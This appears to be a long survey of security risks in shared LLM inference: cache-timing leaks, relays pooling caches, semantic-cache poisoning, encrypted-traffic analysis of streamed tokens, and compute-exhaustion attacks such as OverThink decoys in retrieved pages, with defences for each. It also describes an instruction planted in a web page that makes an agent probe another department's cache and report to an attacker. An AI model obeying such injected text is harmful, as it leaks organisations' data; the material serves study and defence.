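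Two early studies reconstructed cached prompts on engines that the researchers ran themselves. "Early Bird" (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the time to first token to recover prompts piece by piece. PromptPeek (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the order of the answers. Some engines first serve the waiting requests that match the most cached text, so an attacker can send a batch of guesses and tell from the order of the answers which guess was right.

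The token-by-token version of Early Bird needs a cache that matches single tokens, and Addagada notes that vLLM no longer offers that setting. Other engines still match in finer steps than vLLM does. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, tried the Early Bird attack on SGLang, with 467 candidates for the first token of a hidden entry. The attack found the right token 92.4% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters, 33.4% on one with eight billion and 6.2% on one with 1.8 billion. Larger models take longer to process each token, which makes a hit easier to spot. These rates are close to a worst case, because the server handled only one request at a time, which added little noise.

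### Measuring the leak from one request

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, measure such leaks by their single-probe advantage. An attacker sees the timing of one request, or probe, that is equally likely to be a hit or a miss, and has to guess which it was. At advantage a,

probability of a correct guess ≤ (1 + a) / 2

An advantage of 0 means guessing no better than a coin toss, and 1 means always guessing correctly. Sun and Xiao measured advantages of up to 0.98 on an unprotected cluster, which corresponds to a correct guess 99% of the time. With their defence, the estimated advantage was at most 0.07, which corresponds to a correct guess 53.5% of the time.

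An attacker who tests unlikely guesses will do worse than these percentages suggest, because real guesses are rarely half hits and half misses. Suppose the attacker mistakes 1% of misses for hits and 1% of hits for misses, which gives an advantage of 0.98. If only one guess in a thousand is in the cache, a thousand guesses will produce about one true hit and ten false ones, so an apparent hit is genuine only about 9% of the time. The attacker avoids this problem if the response includes an exact count of cached tokens.

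The advantage also depends on how busy the server is and how much work a hit saves. Sun and Xiao could almost always detect a hit on 16,384 tokens when the cluster was lightly loaded. They could not reliably detect a hit on 2,048 tokens, which saved only 20 to 40 milliseconds while requests queued for seconds. Repeating the measurement is of limited use because the first probe puts the guessed text into the cache, so later probes get a hit whether or not anyone else had sent it. In practice an attacker gets about one informative probe per machine until the entry expires.

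### Providers separated their caches, and relays pooled them again

Gu and colleagues published the first broad audit of commercial services and found caches shared between users at 7 of 17 APIs. Providers responded by limiting sharing to a single account, which can mean an organisation, a workspace or a project.

Relays that pool their customers under one provider account undo much of this protection. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter, a large relay. All three providers kept accounts separate when accessed directly, but showed some sharing between accounts when accessed with OpenRouter's own credentials. In the cross-account test through OpenRouter, every request to Groq reported cached tokens, compared with 4.8% of requests to OpenAI. Fireworks did not report cached tokens in that test, but its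 timings gave strong evidence of sharing. The sharing disappeared when each OpenRouter customer supplied their own provider key.

Fahey's comparison shows that the leak exists but not exactly what causes it, since a customer who supplies a key may also get different routing and capacity. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, looked for the cause. They read the source code of relay software to see what happens to a customer's identity, and recorded the requests that left the relay. They then used their own accounts to test whether one customer could read cache entries created by another, changing one part of the path at a time. They counted a result only if control requests showed that the cache was working and that unrelated text did not produce a hit.

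Researchers ran five open-source gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. None of them ties a customer to a particular provider credential by default. When two customers shared a credential, all five gateways let one read the other's cache entries at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Giving the customers credentials from separate provider accounts stopped this in the two gateways where the researchers tried it.

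Whether customers' data leaks can also depend on the path a request takes through a single product. Sub2API kept customers separate on its path to Grok models but not on its general OpenAI-compatible path. When requests passed through two relays, the second could overwrite the identity that the first had preserved. Customers therefore can't tell from the name of a relay's software whether it keeps them separate. Even an honest relay can leak in these ways. A later section covers dishonest relays.

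Sun and colleagues also tested OpenRouter itself, using 28 model labels from its rankings for one week in summer 2026. They chose the labels before they knew any results.

| Result | Model labels |
|---|---|
| At least one route let one account read another's cache entries | 12 |
| No such reads on the route tested | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested | 4 |

The 12 positive labels accounted for 33.7% of the token volume of all 28, but only 7.1% of OpenRouter's total. Neither figure is the share of requests that leak, because a label counts as positive if even one route shared its cache. The many inconclusive results could reflect either undetected leaks or good isolation. Still, the problem is not confined to obscure models.

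Providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, but this rarely protects users of coding agents. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public openings of coding-agent prompts, and all exceeded 1,024 tokens before any private text began. An attacker can therefore start with a long, known opening that many victims use.

Reading the private text that follows is still difficult on real services. On one relay, the researchers recovered a sequence of eight words they had planted themselves, each chosen from four known candidates. Recovering these 16 bits of information took 258 requests, including controls. With 2,048 candidates for each word, the same method would need 98,370 requests. Broader trials stopped early because requests did not reliably reach the same cache. The researchers found no service on which they could dependably recover arbitrary text, so for now relay customers have more reason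 to worry about someone confirming a known document than reading an unknown one.

Relays can't easily solve the problem by opening more provider accounts. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic's direct API separates caches by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with 101 customers in one organisation must put at least two of them in the same workspace. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers create additional organisations themselves.

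A company that goes directly to a provider may still not want all its requests to share a cache. Sun and Xiao point out that an agent can send requests that nobody reviews. An instruction planted in a web page could make the agent test whether another department has used a particular document, then report the answer to the attacker. Anyone with a stolen API key could run the same test. Separation between accounts doesn't help here. In Sun and Xiao's tests, caches separated by account leaked about as much to a probe from the victim's own account as caches with no protection.

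### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache stores whole answers and reuses them for questions that mean roughly the same thing. It represents each question q as an embedding E(q), and returns the stored answer to an earlier question k if

cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ

where cos measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. A hit skips the model entirely, which makes this kind of cache attractive for a help desk that hears the same questions every day. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, which its researchers presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, reports that Azure, AWS and Alibaba have built semantic caching into their services.

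The most obvious leak from a semantic cache shared between users can happen without an attacker. If one employee asks how much leave they have left, a colleague who later asks the same question may receive the first employee's answer. The cache should therefore hold only answers that are the same for everyone.

Timing is also much easier to exploit in a semantic cache, because a hit skips generating the whole answer rather than just part of the prefill. Yan and Zhang tested a semantic cache with 40 medical topics and found gaps of roughly 70 to 450 milliseconds between hits and misses. They could tell whether someone had asked about a given topic 99.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They picked the right topic from all 40 in 54% to 62% of attempts, against 2.5% for guessing. The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact words, since any close paraphrase will produce a hit.

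An attacker can also plant a harmful answer in the cache. They write a question that the cache treats as equivalent to a common one, but that leads the model to give the answer they want. The cache stores that answer and returns it to the next person who asks the common question. A help desk might then give employees a fraudster's telephone number until the entry expires. This is harder to spot than a planted ticket because the victim's own prompt contains nothing suspicious. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) warns that an agent which receives a planted answer may carry the error into its later actions.

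Raising τ makes planting harder but also reduces the number of useful hits. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* argues that this trade-off is inherent, because a cache that accepts different wordings must sometimes accept a wrong one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore proposes reusing a stored answer only if it actually satisfies the new question. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model produce the first few tokens of a fresh answer and also checks that these match the stored one. An attacker can word a question freely but has much less control over how the model begins its answer to someone else's. In the paper's tests, this check reduced harmful hits to nearly zero and kept over 90% of the cache's benefit for ordinary users. It adds a little model computation to each hit, which would otherwise need almost none.

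Exact-match caches can also return the wrong entry if two different inputs produce the same fingerprint. Wu, Ying and colleagues, also at NDSS in 2026, describe six attacks on prefix and semantic caches, some of which use such collisions to corrupt other users' answers or get past content moderation. Images are a particular risk, because two different images may have the same fingerprint if it leaves out part of the image. The makers of six affected systems, including SGLang, acknowledged the flaws, and three of the six (vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix) have fixed them. Operators of older versions should update, because a salt or a separate cache only limits who can be affected.

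### Effects inside a batch

Requests in the same batch can affect one another even if they have no text in common. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router network sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Some designs limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. One customer's tokens can then fill places that another customer's tokens would have taken, which changes the second customer's output. In 2024 Yona and colleagues showed that such changes could reveal another user's prompt. In 2026 Foerster and colleagues described a related leak through dynamic quantisation, in which the engine chooses, as it runs, how coarsely to round numbers. If it uses one scale for a whole batch, unusually large values in one request affect the rounding in the others.

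These leaks depend on how the engine is built. An operator can avoid both leaks by choosing experts and setting rounding scales separately for each request, though this may make the engine slower. Defences that hide only the timing of a cache hit don't prevent them, and Sun and Xiao say that their defence doesn't cover differences in output.

A request can also delay others by giving the engine more work. Since a cache hit reduces that work, an attacker could in principle detect the hit from the timing of unrelated requests sent just afterwards. Sun and Xiao did this in a laboratory with one to four machines. A customer may also fill the cache on purpose to slow everyone down, which the section on exhausting compute covers.

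Sun and Xiao tested whether customers of large services can observe such delays, using smaller current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each trial they sent one request with a prompt of either 64 tokens or about 98,000 or more, and tried to tell which it was from the first-token times of short requests sent around it. The request's own timing easily revealed its prompt length, with advantages of 0.79 to nearly 1. The timing of the surrounding requests showed no effect beyond measurement noise, and the highest upper limit on their advantage was 0.037.

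This also gives a limit for cache hits. The difference between a hit and a miss can't exceed the sum of their differences from no request. If neither a hit nor a miss is easier to detect than the long prompt was, the advantage in telling them apart is at most 2 × 0.037 = 0.074, so a guess would be right at most 53.7% of the time.

The result is encouraging, but it applies only to the models, routes and times that Sun and Xiao tested. They could not choose which machines handled their requests, so many of the short requests may never have reached the same machine as the long one. An attacker who shared a machine with a victim and little other traffic might see more. The test also measured only first-token times, so it would not detect an effect on the content of an answer. A company that serves all its departments from one or two machines is more like the laboratory setup than a large provider,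 so it would need to run a similar test on its own server before relying on this finding.

### Preventing hits or hiding them

Faulty software can also expose customers' data without any timing attack. In 2023 a caching bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles and histories of other people's chats. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, GIFT, that would contain such errors. It encrypts each user's data with a separate key, and only a small trusted program can decrypt the data and process it on the chips. That program also tracks whose data is in each part of the chips' memory and stops the engine from mixing different users' data. The researchers showed that without that program, an engine under an attacker's control could answer a greeting from one user, Bob, as though he were another user, Alice.

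GIFT doesn't try to hide timing. Defences that try to hide it either stop customers from using each other's cache entries, or allow sharing but delay the answer so that a hit looks like a miss. SafeKV, a 2025 design, combines sharing and separation, using a classifier to decide which text is sensitive.

| Defence | Cache reuse between customers | What can still leak | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
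| Separate cache or salt for each customer, as in KVGov | None | Hits within one customer's account | First token 44–46% later on a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Salt placed after a public opening | Public opening only | Whether anyone is using that opening | 1.7–2.5% higher token costs in a replay |
| SafeKV | Text classed as not sensitive | Sensitive text that the classifier misses | No reuse between customers for text classed as sensitive |
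| Mirage | All text | The first guess on each opening | First token after 418 ms instead of 150 ms once delays begin |
| Isonomy, in its faster mode | All text | Delays to other requests, if customers can observe them | About 2% of throughput, and up to 0.25 s at the 90th percentile |
| GIFT | Prevents private data from mixing | Timing | At most 5% of throughput |

The costs come from different models and workloads, so small differences between rows mean little.

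KVGov, Addagada's design, derives each customer's salt from their identity with a secret key K:

salt = HMAC(K, customer's identity)

h₀ = H(salt, first block),  hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next block)

HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can predict without the key. Because the hashes form a chain, a salt in the first block changes the hash of every later block, so another customer's guess will not match, however accurate it is. Calculating the salt adds only about 1.3 microseconds. The main drawback is that customers no longer share cache entries for the identical, harmless parts of their prompts. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, but the case for it depends more on the hash function than on those tests.

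An operator can recover most of the lost reuse by adding the salt just after the public part of the prompt. Addagada estimates that with 2,000 public tokens and 119 private ones, this would keep 92.8% of the time that full sharing saves. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests behind public agent prompts and found that separating everything would raise token costs to between 2.29 and 3.14 times the shared baseline, whereas separating only the private part added 1.7% to 2.5%. The boundary has to fall between blocks, or the last shared block would contain private tokens. Sun and Xiao object that sharing even a public prompt's cache reveals that somebody is using that prompt. This hardly matters for a popular coding agent, but it might for a specialised application with three customers.

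Customers who share a relay must be kept separate at every step to the provider, including retries and any second relay. In a test with NewAPI and OpenAI, Sun and colleagues replaced whatever cache key the customer had sent with one derived from the customer's identity. Cache hits between customers fell from three out of three trials to none, and customers could still reuse their own text. They caution that OpenAI documents this key as an aid to routing requests, not as a security boundary, and that none of the providers they measured offered an enforced equivalent. A company that uses a relay for confidential work is therefore safer supplying its own API key for the provider, though it may lose the relay's lower prices.

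Yan and Zhang designed Mirage around the many guesses an attacker needs to reconstruct a secret. It counts how many different continuations each customer tries after a sensitive opening. The first goes through at full speed. When a second follows quickly, Mirage slows every answer for that opening to about the time a cache miss would have taken. It delays the whole stream equally, so the gaps between tokens stay natural. This reduced the success rates of three published attacks to 0.4% or less and barely affected ordinary requests.

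Leaving the first guess undelayed is a sensible compromise if the attacker wants to recover a long secret, since one guess is very unlikely to be right. But an attacker who only wants to know whether a particular account number is in the cache needs only one guess. When Sun and Xiao replayed Mirage's delays on their own measurements, the first probe leaked nearly as much as without protection. Yan and Zhang allow operators to delay the first request too, but in their test this made a legitimate first visitor wait 417 milliseconds instead of 150.

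Isonomy treats every request as coming from a separate customer by default and hides the first cache hit as well. For each hit on someone else's text, it estimates when the answer would have been ready without the hit, and holds the answer until about then. Misses need almost no delay. A cluster tends to send a request to the machine that already holds its text, where the queue may be shorter or longer than elsewhere, so the estimate has to allow for that difference. When Sun and Xiao deliberately based the estimate on the wrong machine's queue, probes sent just as a machine rejoined the cluster had an advantage of about 0.4.

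The usage record and the bill must also match those of a cache miss, so the customer pays the full input price while the provider still saves the computation. Customers who want the discount for their own repeated text can put their requests in a shared group, but members of that group can then see one another's hits.

Mixture-of-experts models make the timing harder to imitate because it depends on which experts the text uses. A second mode of Isonomy, which fills the saved time with other work instead of predicting it, at first gave attackers an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87 on such a model. After a correction for the content of the text, the estimated advantage was at most 0.034. That mode is considerably slower, keeping only 48% to 77% of unprotected throughput in tests on two machines. The evidence is more limited for the longest cached texts, because Sun and Xiao ran fewer probes on them.

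Isonomy is still a research system, tested on at most eight real machines, and it assumes that customers can't observe one another's load. A company that runs its own server can get most of the protection today by giving each department its own salt in vLLM. Departments can then no longer reuse one another's cache entries, but each still benefits from the cache for its own repeated prompts and conversations.

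## What encrypted traffic reveals to an eavesdropper

An eavesdropper on the network records the encrypted connection between a user and a service, and learns what they can from the size and timing of its packets. Unlike the customers in the previous section, they don't have to share a cache or a batch with the victim.

Web traffic normally travels under TLS (Transport Layer Security), which hides what a message contains but hardly changes its length. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) give the relation as

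size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

where C is a small constant. They point out that this isn't a flaw in the encryption. If a service sent each answer whole, an observer would learn only its total length and how long it took. But most services stream the answer, often one token per message, so the observer gets a size and an arrival time for every token or small group of tokens.

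Microsoft names three kinds of eavesdropper who can see the encrypted traffic: someone on the same Wi-Fi, someone elsewhere on the local network, and a government working through an internet provider. They only listen, so neither the user nor the service can detect them. If an employee uses the company's help desk from a café, the café's network and its internet provider can both record the encrypted traffic. A relay doesn't need to record it, because it already reads the text.

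### Rebuilding text from token lengths

Suppose the help desk answers "Restart the VPN client" and sends each token in its own message with 100 bytes of overhead. The messages are 107, 104, 104 and 107 bytes long, so the tokens have 7, 4, 4 and 7 characters, counting the spaces. Many sentences fit this pattern. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) calculate that there are 795,600 ways to fill in two missing nouns of four and five letters.

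They narrowed the choice by training language models to translate lengths into text, using GPT-4's own answers as examples. Assistants tend to open with stock phrases, so the first sentence was the easiest to recover. The attack identified the topic of 54.5% of first sentences and very closely matched the wording of 28.9%. For whole answers, the figures were 38.0% and 5.5%. The test for a correct topic was lenient, and accepted a guess that alcohol harms sleep when the answer said it harms the liver. On real traffic from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, the success rate for first sentences fell to 17.7%.

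Several services have since hidden token lengths by padding or grouping tokens, so this attack no longer works on them as published. Later researchers looked for patterns that remain when individual token lengths are hidden.

### Traces of speculative decoding

Speculative decoding leaves one such pattern. A faster method guesses several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The engine keeps only the guesses before the first one the large model rejects, so a predictable phrase may produce five tokens in one step and an unusual phrase only one. The timing of the answer's tokens therefore depends on its content.

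*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) measured the timing of encrypted traffic between users and language models. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones, whereas the June 2023 version of GPT-4 showed no difference. On the ChatGPT website, an eavesdropper could use packet times and sizes to tell whether a question was about medicine or programming about 80% of the time, and to identify which of ten languages a story was in about half the time. An attacker who could also make the victim's software send repeated requests could recover phone and card numbers from prompts, but only on open-source systems.

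Such measurements go out of date. A classifier that Carlini and Nasr trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing a month later, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An eavesdropper would have to keep collecting new examples.

Packet sizes show the same pattern more reliably, because a busy network delays packets without changing their size. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. Against a vLLM server using a method called EAGLE, they were right 77.6% of the time when the model's answers varied little and 24% of the time when a setting made them more varied, compared with 2% for guessing. When they trained only on similar questions, accuracy ranged from 20% to 40% across their tests. Padding every token to the same length didn't solve the problem, because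 a four-token message was still longer than a one-token message.

### One conversation in ten thousand

A list of 50 questions is unlike real surveillance, where almost all conversations are about something other than the eavesdropper's target topic. McDonald and Bar Or tried to make the test more realistic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions from packet sizes and times, keeping back 20 of the versions for testing. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the models, on a scale where 100% is perfect and guessing scores about 50%.

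That test mixed the two kinds of question in roughly equal numbers. What an eavesdropper needs is precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic:

precision = r / (r + N × f)

The classifier's precision is r/(r + fN), where r is the share of sought conversations it catches, f is the share of other conversations it wrongly flags, and N is the number of other conversations for each sought one. Suppose one conversation in 10,001 is on the topic the eavesdropper seeks, and the classifier catches it but also flags 1% of the rest. It raises 100 false alarms for one correct detection, so its precision is about 1%.

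At the same ratio, McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision for 17 of the 28 models if the eavesdropper catches only a fifth of the sought conversations. For eight models, precision stays at 100% even when the eavesdropper catches half. For Amazon's two Nova models, it never rises above 0.1%.

The projections of 100% precision rest on a small sample. For several models, precision drops straight from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half of the conversations it is looking for. A single false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary conversations would produce the 10.5% figure, so 100% appears to mean no false alarms in a test of about that size. But a classifier with a true false-positive rate of 0.13% would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms in such a test. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught a fifth of the sought conversations would get more than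 60 false alarms for each one caught. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the results cautiously, and Microsoft repeats that these are projections.

The study also tested only one topic against general-interest questions, so it doesn't show whether the classifier could tell money laundering from tax fraud. But a state could collect far more training data, and more data improved the attack in another test on GPT-4o. It could also watch the same person for months, and several flags on one person are much stronger evidence than one.

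### Applications that undo their provider's protection

A model provider's defences may not protect the user. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a model. In a typical chatbot built on someone else's API, the developer's server receives the provider's padded or grouped messages, unpacks them and sends the tokens to the browser one at a time. An eavesdropper near the user can then again see the length of every token.

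Zhang and colleagues tested six of these deployments by trying to identify which of ten topics a conversation was about. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Deployment | Protection | Medical topics identified | Legal topics identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per packet | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's API | About two tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% |
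| Another developer's chatbot built on GPT | OpenAI's grouping, undone by the chatbot | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot on a vLLM server | Padding, undone by the chatbot | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| API of a vLLM server | Varying numbers of tokens per packet | 87.4% | 85.6% |

The seventh deployment was the providers' own chatbots for GPT, Claude and Gemini, which grouped and padded their messages. Zhang and colleagues considered this the only full defence among the seven. The company's help desk is more like the fourth row, so it can leak even if its provider has made no mistakes.

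The NetEcho attack tries to rebuild the conversation, not just identify its topic. It looks up similar traffic in a collection of example conversations, has a language model write text that fits the victim's packet pattern, and repeats this with better examples. On average, it recovered about 70% of the information in each medical or legal conversation. But the conditions favoured the attacker, who had thousands of examples from the same application, and the medical prompts all asked which disease on a list best matched some symptoms. Some of the recovered text was probably common to many conversations. An employee's free-form question to a general assistant should be harder to rebuild.

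### Models, tasks and agents

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a common test for such attacks in September 2026 (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*), with 60,000 exchanges between a user and a model and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together. They report that an eavesdropper who sends the model no queries can identify it with 97.7% accuracy, the category of prompt with 76.7%, and the agents' task with up to 90.7%.

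The detailed results are somewhat lower than these headline figures. With the model fixed, an eavesdropper could identify the prompt category from the answers' traffic alone 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing, and could identify the agents' task 85% to 86% of the time, against 10%. An eavesdropper watching only one agent in a team could identify the task in 66.5% or 78% of runs, depending on how the team was organised. But when a classifier trained on one form of organisation was tested on the other, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

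It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial services. The 60,000 exchanges used only 60 different prompts, each sent 100 times to each of ten models. The models were small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. The classifier always chose from a fixed list, so it never had to recognise traffic that matched nothing on the list. Accuracy at naming the model was still 92.2% when the list grew to 20 models, but rewording the prompts cut it from 93.2% to 69.5%. Some of the signal may also come from fixed packaging in the messages, since the smallest burst of data was constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten. A provider could easily remove that kind of clue.

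Agents make traffic more distinctive because each tool call adds a pause and a new exchange. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, which recognises the agent a person is using and then infers personal attributes from the agents they use over time. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), AgentPrint identifies agents with an F1 score of 0.866, a measure that combines precision with the share of cases caught. *Detecting Shadow AI* objects to companies using the same method to find agents that staff run without permission, because it requires a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and still gives only a probable answer that names neither the program nor the user.

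### Padding, grouping and shaping

The table gives the measured effect of each defence. The Whisper Leak scores are for GPT-4o mini, which McDonald and Bar Or chose because it was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Effect on Whisper Leak's score | Effect on recognising one of 50 questions (Wei and colleagues) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each message | 97.5% to 92.9% | Accuracy cut by 70% | Up to 8.7 times the data per message |
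| Grouping tokens | 98.2% to 94.8% with groups of five | Accuracy cut by up to 50% | Text appears later and in larger pieces |
| Injected dummy packets | 98.1% to 93.3% | Not tested | Two to three times the traffic |
| Padding every message to one fixed size | Not tested | Accuracy cut by 98% | 230 times the data per message |

The falls in the second column matter more at realistic ratios than their size suggests. One model in the main experiment scored 93.4% without padding, close to the padded result, but its projected precision at a ratio of 10,000 to one was only 1.5% when catching a fifth of the sought conversations. This supports Microsoft's judgement that the padding on its Azure service reduces the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. A better classifier could change that, and the same model still had a projected precision of 100% when catching just one in twenty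 of the sought conversations.

Grouping tokens worked much better on most other models than on GPT-4o mini, and McDonald and Bar Or found that groups of five or more removed most of the risk. Fixed-size padding also adds fairly little data to each answer. If a token takes four bytes, 230 times as much is 920 bytes, so an answer of 500 single-token messages would come to less than half a megabyte. A company could easily handle that much traffic for its own help desk, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users might not want to.

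Cloudflare, which runs models for other developers, added random padding in 2024 after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined, and some never replied despite several reminders, but McDonald and Bar Or don't say which. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens, probably for efficiency, but their models still leaked to varying degrees. The 2026 benchmark doesn't show how well the fixes have lasted, because it didn't test commercial services.

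Microsoft suggests that users who are worried about privacy switch streaming off. This hides the individual tokens, but users have to wait for the whole answer. *Time Will Tell* (2024) shows that the total length and response time can still reveal information. For example, a translation into one language may need many more tokens than the same text in another, so the response time hints at the language. Microsoft also suggests a VPN. This stops the café from seeing which service the employee is using, but the VPN's operator can watch the traffic instead.

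*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) recounts how attackers got past earlier web-browsing defences that hid only sizes or only timing by using whichever feature was still exposed. Traffic shaping hides both by sending packets of a set size at set intervals, with dummy data when there is nothing to send. This uses a lot of bandwidth if the schedule keeps up with the fastest answer, and delays faster answers if it doesn't. NetShaper, a 2024 design, lets the amount sent in each interval vary a little and uses differential privacy to limit what an observer can learn from the variation. It runs on a separate machine in the network path, so one installation can protect several applications without changes to the model or the inference engine.

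Another, simpler option is for the company to collect the tokens into whole sentences on the server that feeds its employees' browsers, pad each message to one of a few fixed sizes, and send the messages at regular intervals. Employees would see the answer arrive a sentence at a time.

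## Exhausting compute and running up costs

An attacker who learns nothing from an inference system can still make it slow or expensive to run. Attackers traditionally overwhelm an online service by flooding it with more requests than its servers or network can handle, and operators respond by limiting the number and size of each sender's requests. The attacks in this section can get past those limits because they need only a few requests of ordinary size, each of which makes the model do far more work than would be expected from the request.

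*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual mechanism intermediate-work amplification. A stage of the system needs more computation as it receives more items, and the attacker increases the number of items without making the request look any bigger. The items are often generated tokens in a language model, and they are candidate boxes around possible objects in an object detector.

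One survey distinguishes the stage at which an attack uses extra compute from the route by which the attacker's input arrives. A model may generate too many tokens because of a user's prompt, a retrieved page, poisoned training data or altered weights. The route determines which checks can detect the attack. For example, a filter can inspect a retrieved page, but if someone has tampered with the model, an ordinary question can trigger the attack and the filter will have nothing to detect. The stage determines which limit will contain the attack. A cap on output tokens works in all four cases because the extra compute goes to generating tokens in each.

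### From sponge examples to reasoning models

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. They often increased both about 30-fold on language models, and made one online translation service take six seconds instead of one millisecond. Most of the effect came from making the models process and generate more tokens. Some also came from reducing the number of zeros in the computation, which certain chips skip to save work. The effect on image classifiers was much smaller, and attacks in a later study raised their energy use by only about 3%.

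A language model stops when it generates an end-of-output token, so later researchers looked for inputs that make this token unlikely. NMTSloth changed a single character or token in a sentence and increased the processing time of translation systems by 85% to 3,153%. Engorgio also delayed this token in chat models, making their outputs roughly 2 to 13 times longer and typically over 90% of the permitted length.

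These figures depend heavily on the output limit the operator sets. NMTSloth found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than most translations need. Gu and colleagues point out that an attack that always reaches the limit will look ten times worse if the limit is ten times higher.

Reasoning models give attackers more opportunity to waste compute, because long reasoning is normal for a hard question and the provider often hides it. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) altered mathematics problems so that the facts no longer fitted the question. The four reasoning models they tested tended to keep re-examining these problems, and gave responses up to 26.1 times as long as for the originals. Altered problems developed on a small model also lengthened the responses of large commercial models.

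Detectors have done badly against this kind of input. In tests of another attack, ReasoningBomb, the detectors missed at least 98.4% of attempts. This is a good reason to rely on limits, which work without recognising an attack.

### Slowing a model without changing its answer

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on reasoning models in applications that retrieve outside content. It assumes that the attacker can edit a web page or file that the application will read. The attacker adds a decoy, an unrelated problem that the model works through at length before answering the user's question. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights and can prepare the decoy by querying the target model or a similar one.

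The answer must stay correct and not mention the decoy, so that the user notices nothing wrong. A log of tool calls, which would reveal many other injections, may also look normal. The clearest sign of the attack is a high number of reasoning tokens on the bill.

Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on questions from three datasets. The table gives the averages for OpenAI's o1.

| Type of question | Reasoning tokens without decoy | Reasoning tokens with decoy | Increase | Accuracy without and with decoy |
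|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passage (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100%, 100% |
| Long web article (FreshQA) | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91%, 95% |
| Murder mystery (MuSR) | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74%, 72% |
| Object placement (MuSR) | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 34%, 30% |
| Team allocation (MuSR) | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 56%, 64% |

With the decoy, o1 used between 7,000 and 8,000 reasoning tokens whatever the question. The 46-fold increase on SQuAD is so large mainly because those questions normally need very little reasoning. The bill can also grow by a smaller factor than the reasoning does, because the customer pays for the long article either way. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a FreshQA question would cost about 1.0 cent without the decoy and 4.4 cents with it.

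The other eight models used 13 to 39 times as many reasoning tokens on SQuAD. Their accuracy mostly stayed about the same, with exceptions such as Claude 3.7, whose accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%.

The decoys' effect varied more among coding agents, raising reasoning by 1.1 to 2.8 times in Claude Code, about four times in OpenAI's Codex, and 10 to 12.7 times in the open-source agent OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. All three still passed every unit test. Newer models are also susceptible. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, though part of that difference may be because newer models generally reason for longer.

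Three commercial and open-source guardrails failed to flag the decoys, which contain nothing harmful. Having another model paraphrase the retrieved text cut reasoning to 0.5–1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy fell from 60% to 40–50%. Kumar and colleagues also suggest basing the amount of reasoning only on the user's question, which the attacker doesn't control. This seems sensible for a help desk, where most questions are easy.

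### Paying for the same text again

An agent's earlier tool results usually stay in its context, so the customer pays to process them again at every later call. If every call includes P tokens of fixed text and each tool result adds T tokens, the total input over N calls is

N × P + T × N(N − 1) / 2

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, quadrupling the number of calls from five to 20 increases input tokens 11.5 times, from 20,000 to 230,000.

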